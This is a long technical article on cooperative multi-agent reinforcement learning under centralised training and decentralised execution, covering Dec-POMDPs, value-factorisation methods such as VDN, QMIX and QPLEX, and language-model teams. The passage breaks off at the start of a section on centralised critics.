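# Cooperative multi-agent learning with centralised training and decentralised execution: joint rewards and emergent collaboration

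## The setting: one reward for the team, shared information in training, local information in action

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains groups of agents to do a task together. An agent is any program that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a unit in a strategy game, a warehouse robot, the controller of one set of traffic lights, or a language model working on part of a question. The setting is cooperative because all the agents receive the same reward, called the joint reward, even when their contributions differ. In the most common form of training, the learning algorithm has access to everything the agents observe and do, but after training each agent acts only on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, or CTDE.

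The appeal of this setting is that the designer only has to specify what the team should achieve. During training, the agents have to learn how to divide the work, who should wait for whom, and whether some of them should do nothing. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting behaviour counts as collaboration, and much of that disagreement depends on details of the formal problem.

### From one agent to a team

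In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the action also influences the next state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1 so that they count for less. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Some methods, such as Q-learning, estimate a value for every action and pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the estimate for the action just taken moves a little towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions that led to high returns become more probable.

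Often an agent cannot observe the state and has only its *history*, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. Its policy then assigns an action to each history.

The standard model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines the model in nine parts, which a toy problem can illustrate. Two agents stand in front of two levers. A coin toss has made one lever live, and only agent 1 can see which. Each agent pulls a lever at the same moment. The team earns 1 if both pull the live lever and 0 otherwise.

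| Part of the Dec-POMDP | Meaning | In the two-lever problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers | Agent 1 and agent 2 |
| States | The possible true conditions of the world, with a probability of starting in each | Left live or right live, half each |
| Actions | What each agent can do; one action from each agent makes a joint action | Pull left, pull right |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | Not needed, since the problem ends after one step |
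| Reward function | One number for each state and joint action, the same for every agent | 1 if both pull the live lever, otherwise 0 |
| Observations | What each agent can perceive | Agent 1: which lever is live. Agent 2: nothing |
| Observation function | The probability of each combination of observations | Agent 1's observation is always correct |
| Horizon | The number of steps | 1 |
| Discount factor | The weight on later rewards | 1 |

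A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history to an action. The best joint policy has the highest expected return from the start. Policies do not take the reward as an input. As Amato points out, the learning algorithm uses the reward to compare policies, and the trained agents can run in a world that gives no reward.

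Agents that share one reward have no conflict of interest, but they may still fail to find the best joint policy. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns nothing if both choose 0, a large prize if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. A team that has settled on 0 is stuck, since either agent that switches to 1 alone incurs the penalty. The team is in an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing its choice alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses this case to prove that an equilibrium of a team with a common reward can be arbitrarily far below the optimum.

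### What the two-lever team can earn

If a single controller receives agent 1's observation and pulls both levers, the team earns 1.0 on average.

If the agents act separately, the most they can average is 0.5. Agent 2's choice cannot depend on the coin toss, so it pulls the live lever half the time whatever it does, even if it chooses at random. Agent 1 has four deterministic policies (pull the live lever, pull the dead one, always left, always right) and agent 2 has two, which makes eight joint policies. Four of them earn 0.5 and the other four earn nothing. In two of the four that earn 0.5, agent 1 ignores what it sees and pulls the same lever as agent 2 every time, so we cannot tell from the score whether agent 1 is using what it sees.

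If agent 1 can send one bit before the agents pull, the team can earn 1.0 again, provided both agents attach the same meaning to the bit. The task doesn't determine whether 0 means left or right, so two teams trained separately may adopt opposite codes and each score 1.0. If agent 1 from one such team is then paired with agent 2 from the other, agent 2 pulls the dead lever every time and the pair earns 0, which is worse than having no channel. Garrido-Merchán works through nearly the same case and concludes that researchers cannot detect this failure from the average score across training runs. Such an arbitrary agreement is called a convention. Researchers expose it by comparing agents' scores with their training partners (self-play) to their scores with partners from a separate run (cross-play).

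Shared codes matter at larger scale too. In *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026), classifiers observe different views of the same object and send messages of a few bits to a receiver, which has to name the object's class. Designing the codes jointly raised the team's accuracy by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the domain. Language models already have a common code, but that is not always enough. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which a team with the evidence divided among its members did worse than a single agent given all of it.

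Even fairly accurate private information can also be worth nothing to a team if acting on it makes the agents too likely to choose different actions. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A central planner with both signals averages 6.0. If the penalty is −2, two separate rescuers do best by following their signals, which averages 5.36. If it is −20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the rescuers do best by ignoring them and always entering the same fixed door, which averages 0. So a team that ignores its observations has not necessarily learned badly, because doing so can be optimal.

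### Three training regimes

Who has access to what, and when, distinguishes the three ways of training a team.

Under centralised training and execution, one controller sees every agent's history and chooses every agent's action, both during and after training. Mathematically, this is a single agent with very many actions. Ten agents with five actions each, for example, have nearly ten million joint actions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, controlled all its units this way.

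In fully decentralised learning, each agent learns from its own history and the joint reward, treating the other agents as part of its environment. Any single-agent method can be used this way. But the other agents are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing.

CTDE lies between fully centralised and fully decentralised methods. Each agent always acts on its own history, but the learning algorithm may use all the agents' histories and actions, and even the true state. Amato says the term has no formal definition and takes it to cover any information or coordination used in learning that will be missing at execution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats CTDE as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Most methods either split the team's value into per-agent values, which let each agent choose its action alone, or train the agents' policies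 with a critic, a value estimator that uses the extra information and is not needed after training.

Centralised training can help a team find its best decentralised policy, but it cannot raise the average reward of that policy. In the two-lever problem, even if a CTDE algorithm has access to the live lever's identity on every training run, the trained team will still average at most 0.5, because agent 2 sees nothing when it has to pull.

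The choice of regime should depend on the conditions of deployment. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a warehouse fleet. If a central scheduler sees everything and issues every robot's orders, the problem is single-agent, and a multi-agent algorithm only makes it harder. If the network is unreliable and each robot has to rely on its own sensors, the problem is a Dec-POMDP. *ACPO* (2026) names power grids and traffic signals as systems in which central control is generally not an option.

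*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) compares decentralised methods with a near-optimal central plan on a simulated system of four deteriorating components, each inspected and repaired by its own agent. The system was small enough to make computing this plan feasible. When all four components had to work, the decentralised methods cost on average 0.3% more than the central plan. When one working component was enough, they cost 10.3% more. This makes sense because without redundancy every component needs looking after, so each agent can attend to its own. With redundancy, how much care one component needs depends on the condition of the other three. Even so, the learned teams beat the best hand-made inspection rules.

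The 10.3% reflects failures of learning as well as missing information, as Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge. Their other test, the Climb Game, isolates failures of learning because nothing is hidden from either agent. Two agents with three actions each can earn 11 if both choose the right action, but risk a penalty of −30 if only one does. Methods that learned a single joint policy reliably earned 11, while a centralised-critic method that updated each agent's policy separately mostly earned a safer 7.

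The effects of partial information sharing also vary. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) computed optimal policies for teams that can pool their information only some of the time. In one case, such a team achieved about 96% of the value of full central control. On a standard firefighting problem, sharing brought no gain because even full central control added almost nothing.

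### Why exact solution is out of reach, and what simulators offer instead

One way to solve a Dec-POMDP is to try every joint policy, but the number of joint policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent can meet seven different observation histories and must choose an action for each, so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies and the pair has 16,384. Over four steps the pair has about a billion, and over five about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

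Better search methods help only to a limited extent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete. This means they are as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for them therefore exists, a result that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. A single agent that observes the full state has a problem solvable in polynomial time. With partial observations, the single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time.

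The proof starts from a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, which asks whether a huge grid can be filled with square tiles so that all neighbours match. Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a problem for two agents. The environment picks two positions on the grid, shows one to each agent, and asks each to name a tile. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other has been shown, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both have memorised the same complete, valid tiling beforehand. Planning for the team is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. A single agent with partial observations can condense its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state of the world. With two agents a belief is not enough, because each must also predict the other's actions, which depend on observations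 it has not seen.

If the agents can communicate so that every observation becomes public, planning becomes a single-agent problem again, as Garrido-Merchán notes. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. They also identified classes that are easier than the general case, such as those in which agents' actions do not affect each other's states or observations. Some of these easier classes can be solved in polynomial time.

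Finding a policy that is guaranteed to be nearly optimal is also NEXP-hard. In practice, approximate planners without this guarantee do rather well on small problems. In tests by Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), reported in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, an earlier exact method planned only 10 steps ahead on a benchmark in which two robots push boxes, and 6 on a grid-navigation benchmark. Their approximate search handled 100 steps of box-pushing and came within 1% of the best possible value. But planners of this type need a complete model of the problem, including every probability, and the benchmarks are tiny compared with the problems posed by a video game or a robot team.

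Most researchers therefore learn approximate policies from large numbers of simulated runs, which makes CTDE a natural fit. The simulator already tracks the true state and generates every agent's observations, so a learning algorithm can use them without extra simulation. Amato traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s, in which economists derived a plan for the whole team and then gave each member its part. Agents that must learn while deployed, with no simulator or shared training phase, can use only fully decentralised methods.

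### Three things that people call emergence

Researchers often say that cooperation "emerged" in a trained team. The word can stand for three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that agents trained on a joint reward develop tactics nobody programmed. Bhustali and colleagues give a modest example with maintenance agents, in a system that needs only one working component. In the best policy that one centralised-critic method found, agents 1 and 2 repaired their components on staggered five-step cycles, although nobody had coded the cycles and the agents had no clock. Agents 3 and 4, whose components cost more to repair, did nothing. Their idleness was sensible here, because the near-optimal central plan also maintained only components 1 and 2, but in other tasks an idle agent is a sign that training has gone wrong. The team's policy still cost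 6.3% more than the central plan.

A different claim, about incentives, is that **agents with individual rewards come to cooperate**. A joint reward removes this question by design, because helping the team and helping oneself are then the same thing. The question does arise if the lever problem is changed so that the agent that cannot see collects the whole prize, sending the message takes 0.1 from the sighted agent's reward, and the two swap roles every round. Over two rounds, each agent earns 0.9 if both always send and 0.5 if neither does, yet in any given round the sighted agent saves 0.1 by staying silent. This is a social dilemma: each agent does better by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate.

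The remaining claim is that trained agents respond to their partners rather than follow a fixed convention that happens to suit them. High scores do not prove this. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents on a game where each agent picks an action and predicts the others' actions, and the team's reward depends on how many predictions are right. Agents that had memory and could observe their two neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97, while agents with no memory and no observations scored 9.23. The teams had mostly learned to act predictably, so agents could predict each other's actions without observing them. When they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed policies, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.62.

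That result is less damning because the networks are capable of better. Tessera and colleagues also trained agents from scratch alongside two partners whose actions ran through repeating cycles, starting from a random point each time so that no prior agreement could help. Agents with memory learned to work out the cycle from what they observed, and agents without observations failed. Tessera and colleagues blame the benchmarks, arguing that agents will usually learn a convention if a convention can solve the task. The two-lever problem with a message is such a task, because a team can score a perfect 1.0 with a code that no outsider shares.

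## Value factorisation: splitting the team's value so that each agent can choose alone

The most direct way to learn from a joint reward is to treat the whole team as one learner and apply Q-learning to joint actions. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(τ, u) of the return to expect when the agents have the joint history τ (all their histories together) and take the joint action u. As in single-agent Q-learning, each step moves the estimate for the action just taken towards a target,

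y = r + γ max Q(τ′, u′),

where r is the joint reward, γ is the discount factor, τ′ is the new joint history, and the maximum runs over every joint action u′ that the team could take next.

With n agents and k actions each, there are kⁿ joint actions (nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each), so every extra agent multiplies the search for the highest-valued joint action by k. A neural network avoids storing a separate value for each joint action, but the algorithm still has to search for the maximum. The joint estimate is also awkward to use after training, because an agent that knows only its own history cannot look up the best joint action.

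The opposite approach is fully decentralised independent Q-learning, in which agent i learns its own estimate Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ). The ten agents need only 50 values between them at any moment, but an agent cannot tell whether a reward came from its own action or a teammate's. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) note in *QMIX* that this method is not guaranteed to converge, because all the agents are learning at once, although it is often a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

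Value factorisation learns one joint value from the joint reward, as a centralised learner would, but builds that value from per-agent values that each agent can use on its own.

### The individual-global-max condition

For this to work, the agents' separate choices have to add up to the right joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this requirement the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. Writing Q_tot for the joint value and "argmax" for the action with the highest value, it reads

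argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)).

Suppose agent 1 values left at 3 and right at 1, while agent 2 values left at 0 and right at 2. The condition then requires the joint value to be highest when agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right, but the other three joint actions can rank in any order.

The condition also helps during training, because ten separate searches over five actions each can find the maximum in the target y, instead of one search over about ten million joint actions.

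Some tasks cannot satisfy the condition. In the two-lever problem, agent 2's values have to favour the same lever whichever one is live, so no per-agent values can match the best joint action in both cases. But if every agent sees the full state and one joint action is best, suitable values always exist, because each agent can value its part of that joint action at 1 and its other actions at 0. The difficulty is learning such values without knowing the best joint action beforehand.

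### VDN: a sum of per-agent values

The simplest factorisation is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, assumed that

Q_tot(τ, u) ≈ Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ).

One training step of their method, VDN, goes as follows.

1. Each agent's network takes that agent's own history and outputs one value for each of its actions.
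2. The algorithm takes the value of the action that each agent chose and adds these values up to get Q_tot.
3. It computes the target y from the joint reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest value at the next step.
4. It adjusts all the networks together so as to reduce the squared error (y − Q_tot)².

If the two chosen actions have values of 2 and 1 and the target is 5, the sum is 2 too low, and the update pushes both values up equally. No one has to specify individual rewards for the agents. The split is not unique, because adding 10 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 10 from all of agent 2's leaves every sum and every choice unchanged. This is why Rashid and colleagues say the per-agent values are, strictly speaking, utilities rather than estimates of a return.

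A sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so VDN always meets the individual-global-max condition. After training, the designer discards the summation and each agent keeps its own network. Sunehag and colleagues compared nine architectures on seven two-player maze tasks, in which each agent saw only a small window around itself. The architectures that decomposed the value beat both independent learners and fully centralised ones. In several tasks, the centralised learner left one agent working and the other idle, which is the lazy-agent problem that VDN was built to prevent.

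### QMIX: a monotonic mixture that depends on the state

A sum of per-agent values cannot represent an action being worth more when a teammate takes the matching one. Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first picks which of two further games the pair will play. The first gives a reward of 7 whatever they do. The second gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to the second game values its best outcome at only 6.5, and the VDN team they trained estimated it at 6.51. The VDN team therefore chooses the first game and gets 7 instead of 8. QMIX can represent the second game exactly.

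QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function of the per-agent values, under one constraint. If any agent's value goes up while the others stay the same, the joint value must not go down:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Functions with this property are called monotonic. Monotonicity guarantees the individual-global-max condition, because switching each agent to the action with its own highest value can never lower the total.

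The system has three kinds of network. Each agent has an *agent network*, which takes the agent's latest observation and previous action, keeps a running memory of its history, and outputs the agent's values. A *mixing network* combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot. *Hypernetworks*, which are networks that output another network's weights, generate the mixing network's weights from the global state. They end with an absolute-value function that keeps these weights from being negative, which makes the mixing network monotonic.

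The state goes through the hypernetworks because, if it entered the mixing network as an ordinary input, the constraint would force the joint value to change with it in one direction only. The hypernetworks let the state change the mixture in any way, so an agent's contribution can count heavily in one state and hardly at all in another.

Training minimises the same squared error as in VDN. At execution, the agents don't use the mixing network, the hypernetworks or the global state. Each agent takes the action with the highest value according to its own network.

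In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) tested QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles. A separate agent with a limited view controls each unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. QMIX learned faster and won more often than independent Q-learning and VDN, with the largest gains on the harder maps and on teams of mixed unit types.

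Because of this constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent any task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at the same moment.

### Why a team settles for 0 when it could earn 8

Son and colleagues devised a small game in which both methods fail. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

If the agents explore by choosing at random, all nine pairs of actions occur equally often. An agent that chooses A then earns (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.33 on average, while one that chooses B or C earns (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4. So A looks worse than B or C, even though the only positive reward requires it.

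VDN has the same problem. With all pairs equally common, the additive fit with the smallest squared error gives each pair the average for agent 1's action plus the average for agent 2's action, minus the average over all nine pairs (−4.44). The optimal pair gets −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, and a pair without A gets −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56.

| Agents' choices | Team earns | Best additive fit | QMIX as trained by Son and colleagues |
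|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | −8.08 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −8.08 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | about 0 |

Each agent's own values now favour B or C, so the team earns 0. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*: agents prefer an action that does tolerably with most of their partners' choices over one that does best but only with the right choice. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) trained VDN on this game and found that it estimated the value of the optimal pair at −6.2, matching the arithmetic.

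If the partner chooses A with probability p, then A earns 20p − 12 on average and B earns −12p, so A is better only when p is above 0.375. Uniform exploration over three actions gives p = 0.333, which is just too low. If the game had only A and B, p would be 0.5, and both agents would learn to choose A. Adding C, a duplicate of the safe action B, is therefore enough to stop them from learning to choose A. Once the agents lean towards B and C, each chooses A less often, and A's average falls further, towards −12.

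QMIX's training on this game did not reach a monotonic function that fits the payoffs better than the values it learned and also picks the optimal pair. Assigning 8 to the optimal pair and −6 to the other eight gives a total squared error of 288, while the values that QMIX learned have an error of about 320. This makes the failure more puzzling than the usual account suggests, since *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the game as one in which even a perfect monotonic fit picks the wrong pair.

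A slightly harder version of the game, used by Wang and colleagues, does expose a limit of monotonic functions. In this version the team earns 6 if both agents choose B or both choose C, and the other payoffs stay the same. The best monotonic fit that ranks A-A first has an error of 486, while the best that ranks B-B first has an error of 344. The fit with the lowest error would therefore make the team settle for 6.

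Rashid and colleagues review several older methods that tackled the problem within independent learning, by making agents slow to lower their estimates of an action's value. One method ignores every update that would lower an estimate. In Son's game, A's estimate would then stay at 8 once both agents had chosen A by chance, and both would keep choosing it. This provably finds the best joint action if the world is deterministic and only one joint action is best. When rewards are partly random, however, the agents will overestimate actions that were once rewarded by luck. Hysteretic Q-learning instead lowers estimates more slowly than it raises them, and lenient learning ignores some of the lowering updates early in training and fewer later.

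### Weighted QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

Three later methods try to remove the limits of VDN and QMIX. They use extra components during centralised training, but each agent still acts on its own values afterwards.

**Weighted QMIX** keeps the form of the joint value but changes how it is fitted. Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX can always represent a function that is highest at the best joint action. The fit goes wrong because it counts an error on a poor joint action as heavily as an error on the best one, so they multiply the errors on joint actions that seem suboptimal by a small weight. In the harder matrix game, a weight of 0.1 on every pair except A-A reduces the correct fit's error from 486 to about 49 and the other fit's error from 344 to about 265, so the correct fit now has the lower error.

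The algorithm must identify the best joint action before it can favour it, so Weighted QMIX trains a second joint value network with no monotonic constraint. One variant gives full weight to joint actions that seem better than the team's current choice, and the other to those that the monotonic estimate currently undervalues. This requires a second full set of networks, and the results were sensitive to its design. On one StarCraft map, *corridor*, plain QMIX with a long exploration phase won some battles, while the weighted versions did poorly until Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture of the extra network.

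**QTRAN** learns an unrestricted joint value and a separate sum of per-agent values. The sum must equal the joint value at the joint action the agents would currently choose, and must be at least as high everywhere else. Under partial observability, a correction term that depends only on the history is added to the sum. On the 3×3 game, Son and colleagues obtained sums of 8.00 for the optimal pair of actions and 6.13 for one of the pairs that earn −12. The second sum is about 18 too high, but this does no harm because the agents still choose A.

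Enforcing these requirements exactly would take an exponential search over joint actions, so QTRAN instead penalises violations on the joint actions that the team samples. One loss fits the joint value, and the other two enforce the equality at the current choice and the inequality elsewhere. The individual-global-max condition is therefore not guaranteed to hold at any given point in training. Amato adds that some readers think QTRAN can represent every joint value that satisfies the condition, although its proofs show only that the values it represents satisfy it.

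Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on a task in which predators earned a reward for catching prey together and were penalised for trying alone. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey, while QTRAN teams hunted. But at the highest penalty the basic version of QTRAN failed, and only a variant with a stricter loss kept improving.

**QPLEX** builds the condition into the network and drops the monotonic limit. It splits every value into two parts, the value of the situation and the *advantage* of an action, which is how far that action falls short of the best one. The best action has an advantage of 0 and the others have negative ones. The joint advantage is a weighted sum of the agents' advantages,

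A_tot(τ, u) = λ₁(τ, u) A₁ + … + λₙ(τ, u) Aₙ, with every λ above zero.

QPLEX can represent any joint value that meets the condition, because the weights λ can depend on the whole joint action. In the 3×3 game, let each agent assign an advantage of 0 to A and −1 to B and C, and set the value of the situation to 8. If only one agent chooses A, a weight of 20 on the other agent gives 8 − 20 = −12. If neither chooses A, a weight of 4 on each agent gives 8 − 8 = 0. These values match the table exactly, and each agent still prefers A.

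Wang and colleagues also found that the value estimates of restricted methods can diverge, which is worse than choosing a poor action. When trained on random data from a two-state problem, VDN and QMIX produced estimates that grew without limit, while those of QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX settled on the right values.

QPLEX needs a more complicated mixer to achieve this generality. An attention module, a network component that determines how much weight to give each input, computes the λ values from the joint history and joint action. Wang and colleagues found that larger modules learned faster on the matrix game, but they chose a small one for StarCraft because larger ones were harder to train efficiently.

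A method that can represent the right answer may still fail to find it. Rashid and colleagues ran a predator-prey task with eight agents, in which the team lost 2 points whenever an agent attempted a capture alone. QMIX never earned a positive return, and QPLEX also failed, even though it doesn't share QMIX's limits on what it can represent. Both versions of weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN did.

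### How much the richer methods help

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. What these methods learn depends on the joint action they currently favour, which determines the data they collect and, in some methods, how they weight the errors. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a *stable point* if training that starts with it favoured can end with it still favoured. A method is sure to find the optimum only if the optimum is the sole stable point and training never drifts away from it.

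None of the methods they analysed passes that test. QPLEX has stable points at suboptimal joint actions because the structure of its advantages prevents the network from rating A-A above B-B while the agents' own values favour B, whatever the data. With Weighted QMIX, the best joint action is not a stable point in some games.

This seems to conflict with Rashid and colleagues' proof that a small enough weight always puts the maximum at the right joint action. Both results can hold because the joint estimate may give several joint actions the same top value, while the agents' own values lead them to choose the wrong one.

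Tao and colleagues address this by factorising in several rounds. Suppose the matrix game has payoffs of 8 for A-A, 3 for B-B and 5 for C-C. The first round might settle on C-C. The second round replaces each payoff with its excess over 5, or with 0 if it doesn't exceed 5. This leaves A-A with a payoff of 3 and every other joint action with 0, which a monotonic mixer can represent exactly. The third round finds no further improvement, so the process stops and keeps A-A.

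In their predator-prey task with eight agents, every method they tested did well when lone captures carried no penalty. As the penalty rose to 5, the earlier methods learned to avoid capturing altogether and earned about 0, while the multi-round method kept hunting. However, as Tao and colleagues describe the method, each agent's network receives the whole team's choice from the previous round, and the stopping rule uses the joint value network. Agents with only their own observations could do neither, so the comparison with QMIX is not like for like.

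On the StarCraft benchmark the ranking is different. Tao and colleagues counted the maps on which each method finished best or worst, allowing ties.

| Method | Maps where it was best | Maps where it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round factorisation | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q (another monotonic method) | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ (a monotonic value plus a correction that is never positive) | 3 | 1 |
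| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

Apart from ResQ, the earlier methods built to go beyond QMIX did worse than QMIX. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that in these battles one agent's action at one moment rarely changes the result much, so a monotonic function is close enough to the truth. (Whether the benchmark is a good test of coordination is a separate question.)

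In 2020, by contrast, Wang and colleagues reported that QPLEX's win rate, averaged over 17 StarCraft maps, was at least 10 percentage points above every rival's, and that it was the best method on up to eight maps. The two studies otherwise agree. QTRAN came last in both, and Wang and colleagues also found weighted QMIX about level with QMIX overall. Each study ranked its own method first, which is a reason to discount QPLEX's lead in the earlier one somewhat.

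Two papers from 2025 suggest that much of the complexity may be unnecessary. One of them, *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applies a simple weighted transformation to the output of VDN or QMIX so that it can represent every joint value that meets the individual-global-max condition. The corrected models beat the originals on a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark and on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They matched or beat QPLEX with smaller mixing networks and more stable training. The paper also says it is not yet clear whether factorisation is the best approach to decentralised control.

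Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, went further and removed QMIX's constraint. The mixing network can then be any function, and nothing in its structure ensures that the agents' separate choices match the best joint one. They argue that ordinary exploration, in which agents mostly take the action they currently value most, produces this match instead. According to their theorem, a solution that fits all the payoffs but leads the agents to the wrong joint action is a saddle point, so training will not settle there.

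The theorem cannot be right as stated. Its loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it can never be negative. A solution that fits every payoff has zero loss, so it is already at the minimum and no step from it can lower the loss.

Their experiments are better evidence. In a matrix game with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0, arranged as in Son's game, the unconstrained version learned the whole payoff table and chose the joint action worth 12, while QMIX chose one worth 0. In a second game, the best outcome was worth 12 and a safe choice always gave 10. QMIX took the safe choice, and the unconstrained version again found the best outcome. The unconstrained version also outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three simulated football tasks.

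For those last results, Hu and colleagues also gave the unconstrained version a bonus reward for visiting unfamiliar states, and replaced the maximum in the target y with the value of the joint action that the team actually took next. They needed the second change because, without the constraint, the agents' separate best actions may not together give the joint maximum until training is complete. Some of the advantage on the larger tasks may therefore come from better exploration rather than the unconstrained mixer, although they report that more random exploration alone did not help ordinary QMIX.

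The evidence suggests that when agents are heavily penalised for attempting a joint task alone, a team using a plain monotonic mixer often gives up on the task, and a richer method can do much better. When such penalties are small, QMIX is hard to beat, and the richer method's extra networks can hurt performance.

### Factorisation for teams of language models

The same method can train a team of language models without changing the models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, used it to decide which agents should communicate. Each team had three agents with different roles, all running on the same frozen language model, plus a final step that combined their answers. In each round, a small trained network for each agent chose whether that agent should switch off, work alone, send messages or receive them. An agent could send to or receive from either everyone or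 selected partners.

The joint reward was the task score minus a penalty for the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the team used. As in QMIX, a mixer with non-negative weights combined the agents' values for their communication choices into one team value. Here the weights depended on both the global state and who was currently connected to whom. After training, the mixer was no longer used, and each agent chose its own way of communicating. Execution was not fully decentralised, because each agent's network also used the internal states of the other agents' networks to choose.

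Li and colleagues tested the system on nine benchmarks of coding, mathematics, general knowledge and question answering. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, average accuracy was 75.0%, against 57.8% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of the gain came from tasks where the agents could contribute different things. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 20% to 46.7%. On a sample of very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it rose only from 42.4% to 43.2%. Consistent with this, agents using a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose to switch off 4.2% of the time on HotpotQA and 21.3% of the time on the expert questions.

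The closest competitor was Agent Q-Mix, an earlier system that schedules communication with an ordinary QMIX mixer. It averaged 71.8% with GPT-OSS-120B and 63.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the new system reached 69.4% with the latter model. To measure the new mixer's contribution, Li and colleagues replaced it with QMIX's and left the rest of their system unchanged. Accuracy fell to 71.83% and 63.24%, which they report as the largest loss from removing any single component. These figures match Agent Q-Mix's averages to the second decimal place, although Agent Q-Mix also selects partners differently and used a different number of tokens. This match makes it doubtful that the test isolates the mixer's effect.

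## Centralised critics: what extra information in training adds

Value factorisation restricts the form of the joint value so that each agent can act on its own part of it. Policy-gradient methods don't need this restriction because each agent chooses its actions with a policy, called the actor, without consulting a value. The critic, which estimates values, is used only in training, so it can take any input the simulator can supply, including the true state and every agent's observations. In theory, this extra input does not on average help agents learn to cooperate, although many researchers assumed it would. Benchmark results are mixed.

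### The policy gradient for one agent

A policy π(a | h) gives each action a probability that depends on the agent's history h and on the parameters of a neural network. To improve the policy, the algorithm estimates how the expected return J would change if the parameters changed. The policy gradient theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

∇J = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ].

E is the average over the histories and actions that occur under the current policy, and Q(h, a) is the expected return after taking action a with history h. The term ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make a more probable. Each action the agent tries moves the parameters along its direction in proportion to its value, so actions with high values become more probable and the others less probable.

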